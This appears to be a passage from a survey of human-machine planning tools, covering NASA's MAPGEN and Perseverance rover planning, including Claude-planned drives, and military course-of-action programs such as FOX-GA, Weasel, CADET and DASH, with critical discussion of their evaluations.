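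Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of exchange in meeting scheduling in *"I Want It That Way"*. Their system turned people's stated preferences into constraints and let them respond to the times it suggested. A diary study with 64 people examined their preferences, and ten people tried a prototype. Meetings are a natural test because someone may not realize she objects to a late Friday slot until the program proposes one.

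These interfaces make a model much easier to change, but users still have to notice that something is missing from it. For example, a user who doesn't know about the clinic would think the western route is excellent.

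## MAPGEN and planning for Mars rovers

MAPGEN, the Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator, helped NASA staff plan each day's work for Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. It combined an automatic planner with an editor that let an operator change the plan by hand. The scientists had new information every day that the planner lacked, because what they wanted next depended on what the rover had just found.

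Bresina and Morris (2007) reported in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that staff were still using MAPGEN to plan for both rovers after more than two years.

### A new plan every Martian day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts 24 hours, 39 minutes and 35 seconds, and NASA wanted to send both rovers new commands every sol. Staff waited for the latest data before they started planning, then had to finish in time to transmit the commands. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that this left 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground.

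The team first used the new data to work out the state of the rover and its surroundings. The scientists then chose their observations with only a rough idea of how much the rover could do. The mission encouraged them to request more than it could do, so that none of its capacity would go unused. Staff added engineering tasks, such as testing a heater. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to turn the combined list into a detailed schedule.

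Each rover ran on solar panels and a battery, and its computer drew so much power that staff had to ration computer time. Suppose the requests add up to nine hours of work and the rover has energy for five. Someone has to drop four hours of observations, and deciding which ones matter least is a scientific judgment. The remaining activities must also obey the flight rules for operating the rover safely.

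The operator then presented the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if they found no major problems, accepted it with small changes. She had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. Staff began writing the low-level commands only after the plan was accepted and signed off, then checked them and sent them to Mars.

### Joining an editor to a planner

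The mission required the developers to build on APGEN, a plan editor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). APGEN held a list of activities, each at a fixed time, and simulated their effects on the rover's resources. It could flag a broken rule but couldn't help fix it. It also had no way to record that two activities depended on each other, so a user could move one measurement without moving another that had to follow it within ten minutes.

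MAPGEN's planner was EUROPA, from NASA's Ames Research Center. In EUROPA, each activity or state lasts for an interval, and its start and end are variables linked to other variables by constraints. A plan can therefore require a picture to start between 10:10 and 10:30 without fixing the exact minute. STRIPS, by contrast, treated a plan as a sequence of actions that each changed the state of the world.

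APGEN and EUROPA kept separate databases, so the developers wrote software to synchronise them in both directions.

| Kind of constraint | Where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The mission's standing description of the rover | The computer must be on during a drive |
| Daily | The scientists' requests for that sol | Measure the atmosphere several times, at least 30 minutes apart |
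| Expedient | The planner's own choices during its search | Use the arm before driving, because the two cannot overlap |

The daily constraints varied unpredictably, and APGEN had no convenient place to enter them, so the developers built a separate Constraint Editor. It let staff add, change or delete the rules for each day's activities.

Ari Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, said in SpaceNews that people could still make the key decisions while the software handled routine tasks and enforced the rules. It applied those rules uniformly to both rovers.

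### Three activities and a satellite pass

Suppose a rover has to warm up a camera, take a panorama and send the pictures to a satellite. The times below are invented, but MAPGEN handled constraints of this kind.

The rover can start work at 10:00. Warming the camera takes 25 minutes. The panorama takes 40 minutes and must start within 10 minutes after the warm-up ends, before the camera cools. The computer then needs 20 minutes to prepare the pictures, and sending them takes 15 minutes. The satellite is overhead from 13:00 to 13:30.

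If *w*, *p* and *s* are the starting times of the warm-up, the panorama and the sending, the constraints are:

- *w* ≥ 10:00
- 25 minutes ≤ *p* − *w* ≤ 35 minutes
- *s* − *p* ≥ 60 minutes
- 13:00 ≤ *s* ≤ 13:15

The program can now work forwards and backwards through these inequalities, which is called constraint propagation. Working forwards, the warm-up can't start before 10:00, so the panorama can't start before 10:25. Working backwards, the rover must start sending by 13:15, so the panorama must start by 12:15 and the warm-up by 11:50. The constraints don't tighten these limits any further.

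The last three columns of the table show an initial plan and two changes to it. The operator first moves the panorama to 11:30, then to 12:10.

| Activity | Possible starting times | Initial plan | Panorama moved to 11:30 | Panorama moved to 12:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the camera | 10:00 to 11:50 | 10:00 | 10:55 | 11:35 |
| Take the panorama | 10:25 to 12:15 | 10:25 | 11:30 | 12:10 |
| Send the pictures | 13:00 to 13:15 | 13:00 | 13:00 | 13:10 |

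The first move shifts the warm-up, because otherwise the camera would be cold for an hour. The pictures are still ready by 12:30, so the time for sending them doesn't change. After the second move, the pictures aren't ready until 13:10, so the program has to delay sending them too.

Every time in the second column belongs to at least one complete plan, but some of the times can't be used together. For example, no plan can include both warming the camera at 10:00 and starting the panorama at 12:15. The program therefore has to recalculate the ranges after each choice. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method, does this quickly for a network of simple time differences like this one, even with many activities.

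If the operator tries to drag the panorama to 12:30, it stops at 12:15. Bresina and colleagues called this a constrained move. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues contrast it with older checking, which let the user put the activity anywhere and reported the violation afterwards.

Rules against overlapping activities are harder to handle. Suppose the second plan also has a 30-minute drive from 12:10 to 12:40, and the rover must stand still to take pictures. The drive could come before or after the panorama, but a network of simple time differences can't represent that choice. The planner has to choose an order, which becomes an expedient constraint. If the operator then moves the start of the panorama from 11:30 to 11:40, the drive has to start at 12:20 instead of 12:10.

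To put the drive first, the operator needed a different command, the super-move, which temporarily lifted such ordering decisions. Bresina and colleagues explain that the program took the activity out of the plan while the operator dragged it, then searched for a valid plan with that activity as close as possible to where she dropped it. If she dropped the panorama at 12:10, for example, the planner could run the drive from 11:40 to 12:10. If it found no valid plan, it kept the old one.

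### Keeping changes small

In the example, after the panorama moved to 11:30, the warm-up could start at any time from 10:55 to 11:05. The program selected 10:55, the time closest to the previous start of 10:00.

MAPGEN kept a reference schedule that recorded the most recent position of each activity. After every change, it displayed the valid plan closest to that schedule, then updated the schedule to match. The operator's manual changes therefore stayed in place unless they broke a constraint or she revised them. When MAPGEN searched for new plans and had to decide which of two activities should go first, it also favored the order in that schedule.

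The reference schedule didn't have to be valid. An operator could sketch where she wanted the activities, even if some overlapped, and have the program turn the sketch into a valid plan.

Without this principle, an operator who moved one picture might find that twenty other activities had moved as well. Each new plan might be valid, but she would have to study it before she could defend it at the meeting. However, a program that always stays near the current plan is less likely to reveal a better plan that is very different. A pilot who anchored on the first suggested route had a similar problem, although the MAPGEN operator had chosen much of the first plan herself.

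### What the operators used and avoided

MAPGEN offered several degrees of automation. A list called the hopper held activities that were not in the plan, and the operator could have the planner insert all, some or just one of them.

| Command | What the operator chose | What the program chose | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Which activities to include, and when | Rare |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | When to do them | Frequent |
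| Place selected goals | One activity and its approximate time | The exact time | For finer control |

"Plan all" was the most like a traditional automatic planner, and its plans came close to the largest possible number of science observations. But operators found the plans' structure hard to explain at the approval meeting. The plans were also often worse on preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing, or how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands.

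With "plan selected goals", the operator might add the panorama and its warm-up, look at the result, then add two spectrometer readings. Early user tests had indicated that a plan built entirely by the program was too hard to analyse in the time available. Adding a few activities at a time let operators understand and adjust the plan as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any point, which was useful with a deadline approaching.

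Repeating this command until the hopper was empty produced a plan similar to the one from "plan all", so the operators seem to have accepted the extra work mainly to understand the result. They avoided the trouble that Woods's circuit engineer had with a finished layout.

The evidence comes from the developers' observations and does not include counts of how often operators used each command. Bresina and colleagues also did not test whether building a plan gradually helped operators catch mistakes. Their account is still more informative than the overall use of MAPGEN, which operators could not easily refuse because it was a required part of the mission's system. Operators could choose among its commands, however, and they passed over the most automatic one.

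### Why an activity would not fit

The developers' clearest lesson was that operators needed better explanations of the planner's behavior. Operators especially wanted to know why it couldn't insert an activity at a particular time, or why an activity would not move past a certain point.

MAPGEN did have one kind of explanation, the minimal nogood, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but would be consistent if any one were removed. Suppose the operator in the example wants the panorama to start at 12:30. The nogood contains that start time and three other constraints: the panorama takes 40 minutes, preparing the pictures takes 20 minutes, and sending must start by 13:15. The pictures wouldn't be ready until 13:30, which is 15 minutes too late. The explanation leaves out the warm-up because it plays no part in the conflict.

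An operator could read those four facts and see several remedies, such as taking a shorter panorama. But during the real mission, a nogood could involve hundreds of constraints. Operators found the explanations useful for editing constraints, but during plan building only the developers used the explanations, to debug the system.

The explanations were so long partly because the operator and the program built the plan in stages. The planner might arbitrarily put the arm before the drive, and an hour later the operator might add an observation whose constraints clashed with that order. The order might in turn depend on several others. MAPGEN also broke each activity into smaller ones, all of which could appear in the explanation.

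Bresina and colleagues worked on shortening these lists. Their first step replaced all the parts of an activity with its total length when only the length mattered. The second combined chains of facts that the operator already knew, such as the lengths of activities and the scientists' rules for the day. On examples from the mission, the two steps typically cut explanations to a tenth of their length. An explanation with 300 constraints would still have about 30 items, which is a lot to read under time pressure. The researchers proposed a further step that would summarise long, indirect chains of the planner's own ordering decisions, and wanted users to be able to expand any part of a summary they didn't understand.

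A plan can also contain several conflicts. MAPGEN's Constraint Editor showed one at a time and waited for the user to fix it. The developers thought it might be better to pick the conflict that was easiest to understand, or a single constraint whose removal would resolve several conflicts. Either method might require listing every conflict, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the plan.

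*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) continued this work and added recommendations for resolving a conflict. These help because an operator who knows why the panorama won't fit still has to decide what to change.

Explanations mattered more in MAPGEN because its search could stop before it had found a plan or established that there was none. A complete search could have kept an operator waiting too long, so MAPGEN limited the effort spent on each activity according to its priority and rejected any activity that exceeded its limit. A rejected activity might therefore have been impossible to schedule, or it might have fitted if the program had searched for longer. The operator would need to know which before telling a scientist that the observation couldn't be done.

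An iPass student could delete a puzzling suggestion, but a rover operator who couldn't move an activity had to know what was blocking it before she could do much about it. She also had a room of scientists waiting for an answer.

### Preferences, exceptions and trade-offs

Operators also couldn't tell MAPGEN what made one valid plan better than another. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't say that wider spacing was better. She could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't ask for it to be as near noon as possible. Operators could get closer to what she wanted by repeatedly tightening and loosening the constraints, but this took too long.

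A planner that uses preferences needs a way to combine them. Suppose three scientists score two schedules out of ten, giving the first 9, 9 and 2 and the second 6, 6 and 6. The first schedule wins on total score, by 20 to 18, but the second wins if each is judged by its lowest score, by 6 to 2. A Pareto comparison keeps both, because it rejects a schedule only if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The developers already had efficient methods for these kinds of comparison, under certain assumptions about the preferences, and were adding them to MAPGEN, but the mission can't choose among them on mathematical grounds alone.

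Operators sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan. But MAPGEN kept the underlying plan valid at all times, because EUROPA couldn't propagate information through a plan that violated constraints. The developers designed a way for operators to switch rules off and on, much as users of the Air Force's airlift scheduler could, but never got to implement it.

Operators wanted to lock part of a plan so that MAPGEN would not change it. The developers thought it would also help if the program could answer questions about trade-offs, such as what to remove so that the rover could drive farther, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole one would not. Another idea was to present several plans that differed in important ways, which might have compensated for MAPGEN's tendency to stay close to the current plan.

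The developers often could not fix these shortcomings while the rovers were operating, because the mission restricted changes to its software and some of the problems were difficult.

### Did MAPGEN increase the science?

Ai-Chang and colleagues wrote that MAPGEN let engineers build more complex plans that achieved "more science in less time than they otherwise could have". This is plausible, because operators who don't have to check every flight rule by hand have time to try more arrangements.

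But neither their paper nor the one on MAPGEN's shortcomings reports a comparison that would show whether there was a gain, or how large it was. The developers could have had two trained operators plan the same sol from the same requests, one using MAPGEN and the other using APGEN alone. They could then have compared how long each plan took and asked scientists to rate the plans without knowing which tool had produced which.

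Counting observations would not be enough to judge a plan. If a rover has 100 minutes to spare, it could take ten pictures at ten minutes each or make one long spectrometer reading. The pictures would count as ten observations and the reading as one, though the reading may be what the scientists most need. "Plan all" did well on this kind of count, but the operators still preferred plans they had shaped themselves.

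Bresina and Morris call MAPGEN a successful introduction of mixed-initiative planning into a mission, and its long use in a mission-critical role supports that claim. MAPGEN faced fewer obstacles than MYCIN or CONFIG. Someone had to produce a plan every sol anyway, the tool was built around an editor that JPL had already used on several missions, and the operator who did the work also benefited from it.

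### From Curiosity to a planner aboard Perseverance

Lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of M-SLICE, which Bresina and Morris describe as part of the baseline ground system for the Mars Science Laboratory mission, whose rover, Curiosity, landed in 2012. This is evidence that the mixed-initiative approach carried over to another mission, but it doesn't show how well M-SLICE met the operators' requests for explanations and preferences.

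Perseverance landed in February 2021, and the mission later moved part of the scheduling from Earth to the rover. For its first two and a half years, the rover carried out activities at times that staff on Earth had set in advance. On 5 October 2023, the mission switched to software called On Board Planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it adjusts the schedule on the spot to suit current conditions and the time that activities actually take.

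Suppose staff allow an hour for a drive because the ground may be difficult, and the rover finishes in 40 minutes. With a fixed schedule, it waits for 20 minutes, using energy. An onboard planner can start the next activity early or use the spare time for something else. If the drive takes 70 minutes, the planner can rearrange the later activities without waiting for instructions from Earth. STRIPS's execution monitor did a similar job, but a rover also has to manage a whole day's energy and communications.

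Chien and colleagues write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that, according to a paper, the software raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. This claim is more definite than any made for MAPGEN, but its meaning depends on what counts as productivity and what the comparison was. If the researchers compared the rover's work before and after October 2023, for example, easier terrain or more experienced staff could account for some of the difference.

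The change also affects what people approve. A MAPGEN operator defended a single schedule that gave a time for every activity. Perseverance staff have to accept that the rover may follow a schedule none of them has seen, so they need to be confident in the limits they set for it. They may also need explanations both before and after the plan goes to Mars, first of why an activity might not fit, and later of why the rover did it at a different time or left it out.

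### The drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned mostly by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude is a learned planner and has no hand-written model of what each action requires and changes. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

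Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover by hand. Drivers on Earth lay out waypoints, places where the rover picks up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software steers around obstacles, but it relies on the view from the rover, which doesn't extend far ahead. Mistakes can be permanent, as when Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

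For the demonstration, JPL's engineers gave Claude high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers supplied information from their years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was developed for the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

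The engineers then ran the commands through their daily rover simulation, which modelled more than 500,000 variables to check where the rover would go and predict hazards. Drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Part of Claude's route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more precisely.

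JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That may be true of Claude's first draft, but the route the rover received included the drivers' changes. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that drivers also planned the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's own images. AutoNav could choose a path only inside marked "keep-in zones".

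JPL also says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account contradicts this, since the drivers could consult ground-level photographs that Claude didn't have. The drivers changed the route at the corridor because of these photographs, and Claude might have drawn that part differently if it had seen them.

Across the four jobs in planning, Claude proposed most of the route, the simulation and the drivers checked it, the drivers decided what to send, and the rover carried it out with some autonomy. This resembles the arrangement in which a machine proposes and a person approves, with a powerful simulation added to help check the plan. The simulation could test whether the commands were compatible with the rover and its map of the ground, but it could not detect sand missing from the map.

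### What the two drives left unmeasured

The drives showed that engineers could fit a language model's route into their normal process and get the rover safely to the end, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the model is. If 30 percent of its routes were unsafe, two drives in a row would still go well 49 percent of the time. Both routes had also been through the simulation and the drivers' review, so the results can't show what would have happened with Claude's unedited waypoints.

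AutoNav further complicates the comparison because the rover may steer around a rock close to its waypoint route and still arrive safely. A fair measure of Claude's planning would count the faults in its proposals before anyone corrected them, and record whether the simulation, the drivers or the rover caught each one.

NASA's map compares Claude's route with the path the rover actually took. It doesn't include a route that a human driver planned independently over the same ground, so it can't show whether Claude's route was shorter, safer or better placed for science than a human's. Researchers could have Claude and human drivers plan the same drives from the same images, then ask other drivers to judge the routes without knowing who planned them. Past drives would provide plenty of cases at no risk to the rover.

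Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that the engineers estimate it will halve the time spent planning routes. The actual saving depends on how long drivers take to check a route they did not draw. Suppose a driver spends two hours drawing a route and one hour checking it. If Claude drew the route instantly, she would save two-thirds of her time, but only a third if the unfamiliar route took two hours to check. MAPGEN's operators found a plan easier to defend when they had built it up in small pieces, so checking may take longer when Claude draws the route.

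The two drives also did not test how the drivers' attention would change after fifty good routes. The drivers knew they were taking part in the first demonstration of its kind, and probably checked Claude's work more closely than they would on an ordinary day.

In August, Loupia (2026) reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that the rover was covering almost all of its distance without direct human intervention, thanks to AutoNav. Planning with a language model was apparently not yet routine, as she wrote that NASA was still testing the AI tool for preparing routes. She may have been referring to the December drives or to later trials.

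## Military courses of action, from FOX-GA to DASH

Mars rover teams plan around terrain, power and time. A military staff must also plan against an opponent who will react, so a plan's merit depends partly on what the other side does. The military calls each candidate plan put before a commander a course of action, or COA. Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs that propose courses of action, predict the enemy's, or work out the details of one a commander has outlined.

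### Why a staff considers only a few options

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes how a US Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, plans an operation. Four or five officers do most of the work, often in a tent attached to a truck, drawing on acetate sheets laid over maps. They start from the commander's statement of what the operation is for and how it should end, then present each course of action as a sketch and a short written statement.

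A commander typically considers at least three courses of action, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd et al., 2016). These must differ in some important way, such as how they use the available forces. The staff then wargames each one by stepping through the operation and asking what the enemy might do, how their own side would respond, and whether they would have enough time and supplies. They record the results in a synchronization matrix, a large table with a column for each period and a row for each function, such as logistics or intelligence. The wargame is meant to test whether the plan is feasible, not to script the battle. The commander then compares the results and chooses a course of action.

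A staff should test each of its own options against each of the enemy's, so the number of pairs to wargame grows quickly. Hayes and Schlabach estimate in *FOX-GA* that wargaming one pair by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes. Three options on each side make nine pairs, which take 90 to 135 minutes. Ten of the staff's options against six of the enemy's would take 10 to 15 hours, by which time the situation may have changed. Staffs therefore rarely explore more than a handful of options, and sometimes only one.

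### Breeding plans with FOX-GA

Hayes and Schlabach built FOX-GA in the late 1990s to give staffs more courses of action to choose from. The officers supplied the mission and a set of likely enemy options. The program searched for good responses and showed the officers the best 10 to 20. They then picked three to five to develop in detail.

FOX-GA described each plan with 36 binary digits, which recorded ten choices, such as how to arrange the units and when to use the reserve. That allowed about 45 billion valid plans. The program could score 50 a second, so scoring them all would have taken more than 28 years.

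FOX-GA used a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. The program starts with random plans, combines pairs of them to make new ones, and keeps the better results. Suppose two plans have the codes 110010 and 001101. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the second halves gives 110101 and 001010. If one parent has a good first half and the other a good second half, one child may be better than either parent. The program also occasionally flips a random digit, so it can try choices that neither parent contained. FOX-GA did best after 200 to 300 rounds.

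FOX-GA needed a very fast war game to score its plans. Training simulations could take several hours to play one battle, so Hayes and Schlabach wrote their own war game, which took about 95 percent of the programming effort. It reduced the terrain to a coarse grid, estimated losses from the relative strength of the two sides, and stopped after 20 steps at most. A plan's score was its average over six battles, each against a different fixed enemy option.

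The two researchers considered such rough scores good enough, since officers would reassess the best plans themselves. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A plan that scores 9 against five enemy options and 0 against the sixth averages 7.5, which beats a plan that scores 7 against all six. The average also treats the six options as equally likely. If intelligence officers think the sixth has a 50% chance, the first plan's expected score falls to 4.5. They can apply that estimate only if they see the plan's score against each option.

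Genetic algorithms also tend to fill their final list with near-copies of the best plan. FOX-GA prevented this with niching, a technique that preserves variety. It grouped plans by how they arranged the units, because officers saw plans with different arrangements as different ideas. When two parents produced two children, the program kept the best of the four, then the best of those with a different arrangement. If three of the four used arrangement A and scored 9, 8 and 7, while the fourth used B and scored 6, it kept the plans that scored 9 and 6. The officers got a more varied list, but it left out some higher-scoring plans.

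Hayes and Schlabach compared FOX-GA's search with two simpler ones. Random search found much worse plans than FOX-GA. A method that improved random plans through small changes found plans with 45 different arrangements, against 23 for FOX-GA, but FOX-GA's plans were better when the two were compared within the same arrangement. All three methods scored plans with FOX-GA's own war game, so the comparison tests the search, not whether the plans would work.

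The prototype handled a single scenario. Officers who saw early demonstrations responded well, and Hayes and Schlabach had scheduled a detailed user evaluation for the summer of 1998. The researchers were most surprised by how much acceptance depended on the interface, including the control it gave officers over the inputs and the final choice. FOX was still in development when *Distributed course-of-action planning using genetic algorithms, XML, and JMS* (Ruda, Burge and colleagues, 2001) described an open architecture meant to make such systems easier to extend to new kinds of scenario.

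### Weasel and the enemy's options

FOX-GA needed someone to specify what the enemy might do, and its companion program, Weasel, helped with that earlier step. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that even the experts among the analysts they observed overlooked relevant enemy options. Some analysts had trouble going through all the combinations while keeping the constraints in mind. Others fixed on an assumption, often without stating it, and forgot to question it when circumstances changed.

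Analysts entered their assumptions into Weasel, which listed every arrangement of enemy units consistent with them. Suppose the enemy has three units and can place each on either of two roads, giving eight arrangements. If an analyst assumes that the enemy will cover both roads, Weasel removes the two arrangements with all three units on one road, leaving six. Switching off the assumption restores those two. Analysts could read Weasel's fixed rules but not change them.

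The designers deliberately left the rest to people, including deciding which assumptions were reasonable and which options deserved attention. They wrote that humans were already in the loop and that the challenge was to add the computer in a way people would accept. Weasel covered only likely enemy options. Analysts also have to consider unlikely but very dangerous ones, which the designers had no efficient way to search for.

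Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force tested Weasel. Five were experts with at least six years' military experience, and the other 13 had less. They each listed enemy options for three scenarios, and they used three methods. In one, they made their own list and then chose between it and Weasel's. In another, they made their own list and revised it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with Army experience scored every list out of ten, and their scores agreed closely.

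Working by hand, the experts produced significantly better lists than the less experienced group. With Weasel, the less experienced group improved significantly, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The experts' scores did not change significantly, but with only five experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The third scenario tested brittleness. Weasel's list for it left out every option in which the enemy covered all the approaches, and the evaluators scored that list very poorly. On average, people's lists were no worse after they had seen Weasel's. But five people repeated its omission, while only one person made it when working by hand. (In one sentence Hayes and colleagues give the number as three.) Three of the five were experts, more than half of the experts in the study, compared with two of the 13 less experienced participants.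 The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign that experience protected people, just as it had not protected the airline pilots from the poor route.

Hayes and colleagues had hoped that people would copy fewer mistakes if they made their own list first, but four of the five who repeated the omission had worked in that order. This counts against relying on that order as a safeguard. It doesn't show that working first makes people more vulnerable, because two of the three methods had that order, so about three of the five would be expected by chance.

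They also suggested that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than the risky single route in the flight-planning study. That seems right when the person can add what is missing, but an analyst who doesn't notice a missing enemy option won't prepare for it. FOX-GA won't correct the omission, because it tests its plans only against the enemy options it receives.

### CADET against a human staff

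CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, handled the next and slowest part of the work. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, it expanded the commander's outline, typically two to 20 broad activities, into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions. The officer could then change the outline and run the program again, or edit the detailed plan directly.

CADET expanded one activity at a time, assigned units and times to the new actions, and estimated routes, losses and supplies as it went. Kott and colleagues wanted these calculations closely linked because each affects the others. A unit that takes a longer route arrives later and uses more fuel, so it may need an extra stop for supplies, which delays it again. They judged SIPE-2, the planner inside SOCAP, too weak at scheduling and at anticipating an adversary. For each friendly action, CADET estimated the enemy's reaction and then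 added a counteraction, much as officers do in a manual war game.

They also rejected methods from game theory, which produce their own strategy, because CADET had to follow the commander's. For the same reason, they could not claim that CADET would find the best plan. If the commander's outline was poor, the detailed plan would be poor too.

To test CADET, Kott and colleagues took five scenarios from Army exercises, along with the synchronization matrices that human staffs had written for them. They ran CADET on the same scenarios, and a retired officer reviewed its output, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, then graded the plans without knowing how each one was made.

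The researchers thought some judges might be biased for or against computers, so they prepared a disguised copy of every plan. They made the human plans look machine-made by correcting the spelling and standardizing the terms, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the computer's plans. The judges graded the plans from one to ten, where five meant typical Army quality.

| Who made the plan | Mean grade in original style | Mean grade in disguise (worked out from the other figures) | Overall mean |
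|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 5 | 4.4 |
| CADET, after light editing | 4.4 | about 4 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET performed on a par with the human staffs. The overall difference of 0.2 was far from statistically significant, but the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Each judge graded four plans, for 36 gradings in all. If these were independent and split evenly, the results would be consistent with CADET being anywhere from a point and a half worse than the staffs to a point better. The study therefore rules out a very large gap in quality but can't establish that the two were equal.

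The disguises may have affected the scores more than authorship did. Human plans scored about a point higher when someone tidied them, and CADET's scored slightly lower when someone made them messy. Kott and colleagues found no bias against computerized-looking plans. The pattern could be chance, but it suggests that neatness affects how competent a plan looks, even to senior officers. Some judges disliked the length of CADET's matrices and apparently assumed that a staff had wasted time on so much detail.

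The saving in time was much clearer. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, mostly for review, compared with an estimated 16 person-hours for a human staff. Kott and colleagues call this almost two orders of magnitude, though their figures give a factor of 40. The commander's wait would shrink by less, from three or four hours to about 22 minutes, because four or five officers share the manual work. The estimate for human staffs came from people familiar with similar exercises, and CADET's figure leaves out the time to enter the outline because the researchers expected outlines to arrive in digital form.

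### Few edits, and a matrix that was hard to read

The blinded comparison tested finished plans. To see how officers worked with such a program, the Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth combined CADET with tools for drawing the sketch and entering the written statement. Rasch and colleagues report that eight officers tested the combined system, ICCES, over three days. (Kott and colleagues, describing the same experiment, report two teams of eight.) After a day of training, four planned by hand while the other four used ICCES, and they swapped on the third day.

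Some officers worried that computers would make commanders cautious, predictable and dependent on fragile equipment, since a computer, unlike a paper map, is useless with a hole in it. In the experiment, the tools did not appear to make plans more formulaic, since the officers still invented the courses of action themselves. But the experiment had only two groups and two scenarios, so it could hardly have detected a gradual change of that kind, and Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical validity.

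The officers changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the computer's matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that the officers agreed with most of the plan. But the researchers also found that the officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, although it used the Army's standard format. The officers may have left entries alone because they couldn't easily read them, so the low rate of changes doesn't establish that they agreed with the plan.

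Rasch and colleagues suggested that a synchronization matrix works well as shorthand for your own reasoning but poorly as an explanation of someone else's. Two abbreviated words in a cell can remind officers of the three hours they just spent arguing about a supply stop, but officers who get the same cell from CADET have had no such discussion. CADET's matrices were also much more detailed than usual. The researchers concluded that such a system needed an animation to show people the plan. The officers asked that changes made in the matrix also update the sketch and statement, which ICCES couldn't do.

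The officers learned the system easily. Training took four hours, mostly on how to work around the prototype's faults, and the researchers thought a finished version would need less than one hour. Almost all the time savings came after the officers had entered the outline. Drawing the sketch on a computer was not necessarily faster than drawing it on acetate, but every later step could reuse it.

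### Deep Green: preparing options in advance

Rasch and colleagues thought that staffs treated planning and execution as separate activities because planning was too slow to keep up with events. In 2008, DARPA began the Deep Green programme, which aimed to join the two. A commander would sketch options on a map, the system would simulate futures that might follow, and the staff would prepare further options for those futures before needing them.

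The difficulty is the number of ways an operation can unfold. Suppose each side has three options, which gives nine possible openings. If each opening then branches two ways at five later points, there are 288 possible outcomes. A staff working by hand, at 12 minutes per outcome, would need nearly 58 hours to go through them. A computer can simulate them all, but the officers still can't prepare for that many.

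Once the commander has chosen an option and the staff knows the enemy's choice, only one of the nine beginnings remains, with 32 endings. If reports then show how the first two turning points came out, eight endings are left, and the staff can think about what it would do in the most likely or the most harmful of them. Officers can do this thinking before a decision, when they are under less pressure than in the minutes after a surprise.

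Planning ahead in this way protects a commander only against futures that the simulation includes. If the enemy does something nobody modelled, the staff may be less prepared than usual, because it has spent its time on the wrong branches. The system would also need to detect when events no longer match any of its simulated futures. A system that always reports the closest match could give the commander false confidence that events are still within the plan.

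DARPA's aim of preparing options early is sensible, but the aim alone is not evidence that commanders made better decisions or that units adopted the complete system.

### From game-playing programs to language models

FOX-GA and CADET relied on hand-written rules about military operations. Another approach is deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Programs trained this way have reached expert level in strategy games by exploring large numbers of options, and *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) points to the technique as a source of innovative strategies. However, game players know the rules and can see who has won, while a military staff may not know what forces the enemy has.

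Other projects focus on testing plans. In *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning*, Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2019) treat a plan as a hypothesis. They consider creating a plan an art but think testing it requires science, which makes simulation a natural complement to a human planner. Price, Coutino and Moore (2025) examined a language model in the analyst's role in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*.

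### DASH: ten options in eight seconds

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams quickly built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools with military personnel working on the same kinds of problem. After the first experiment, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

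| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Match available weapon systems to targets | Plan a sequence of actions involving several kinds of force |
| People without the tools | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
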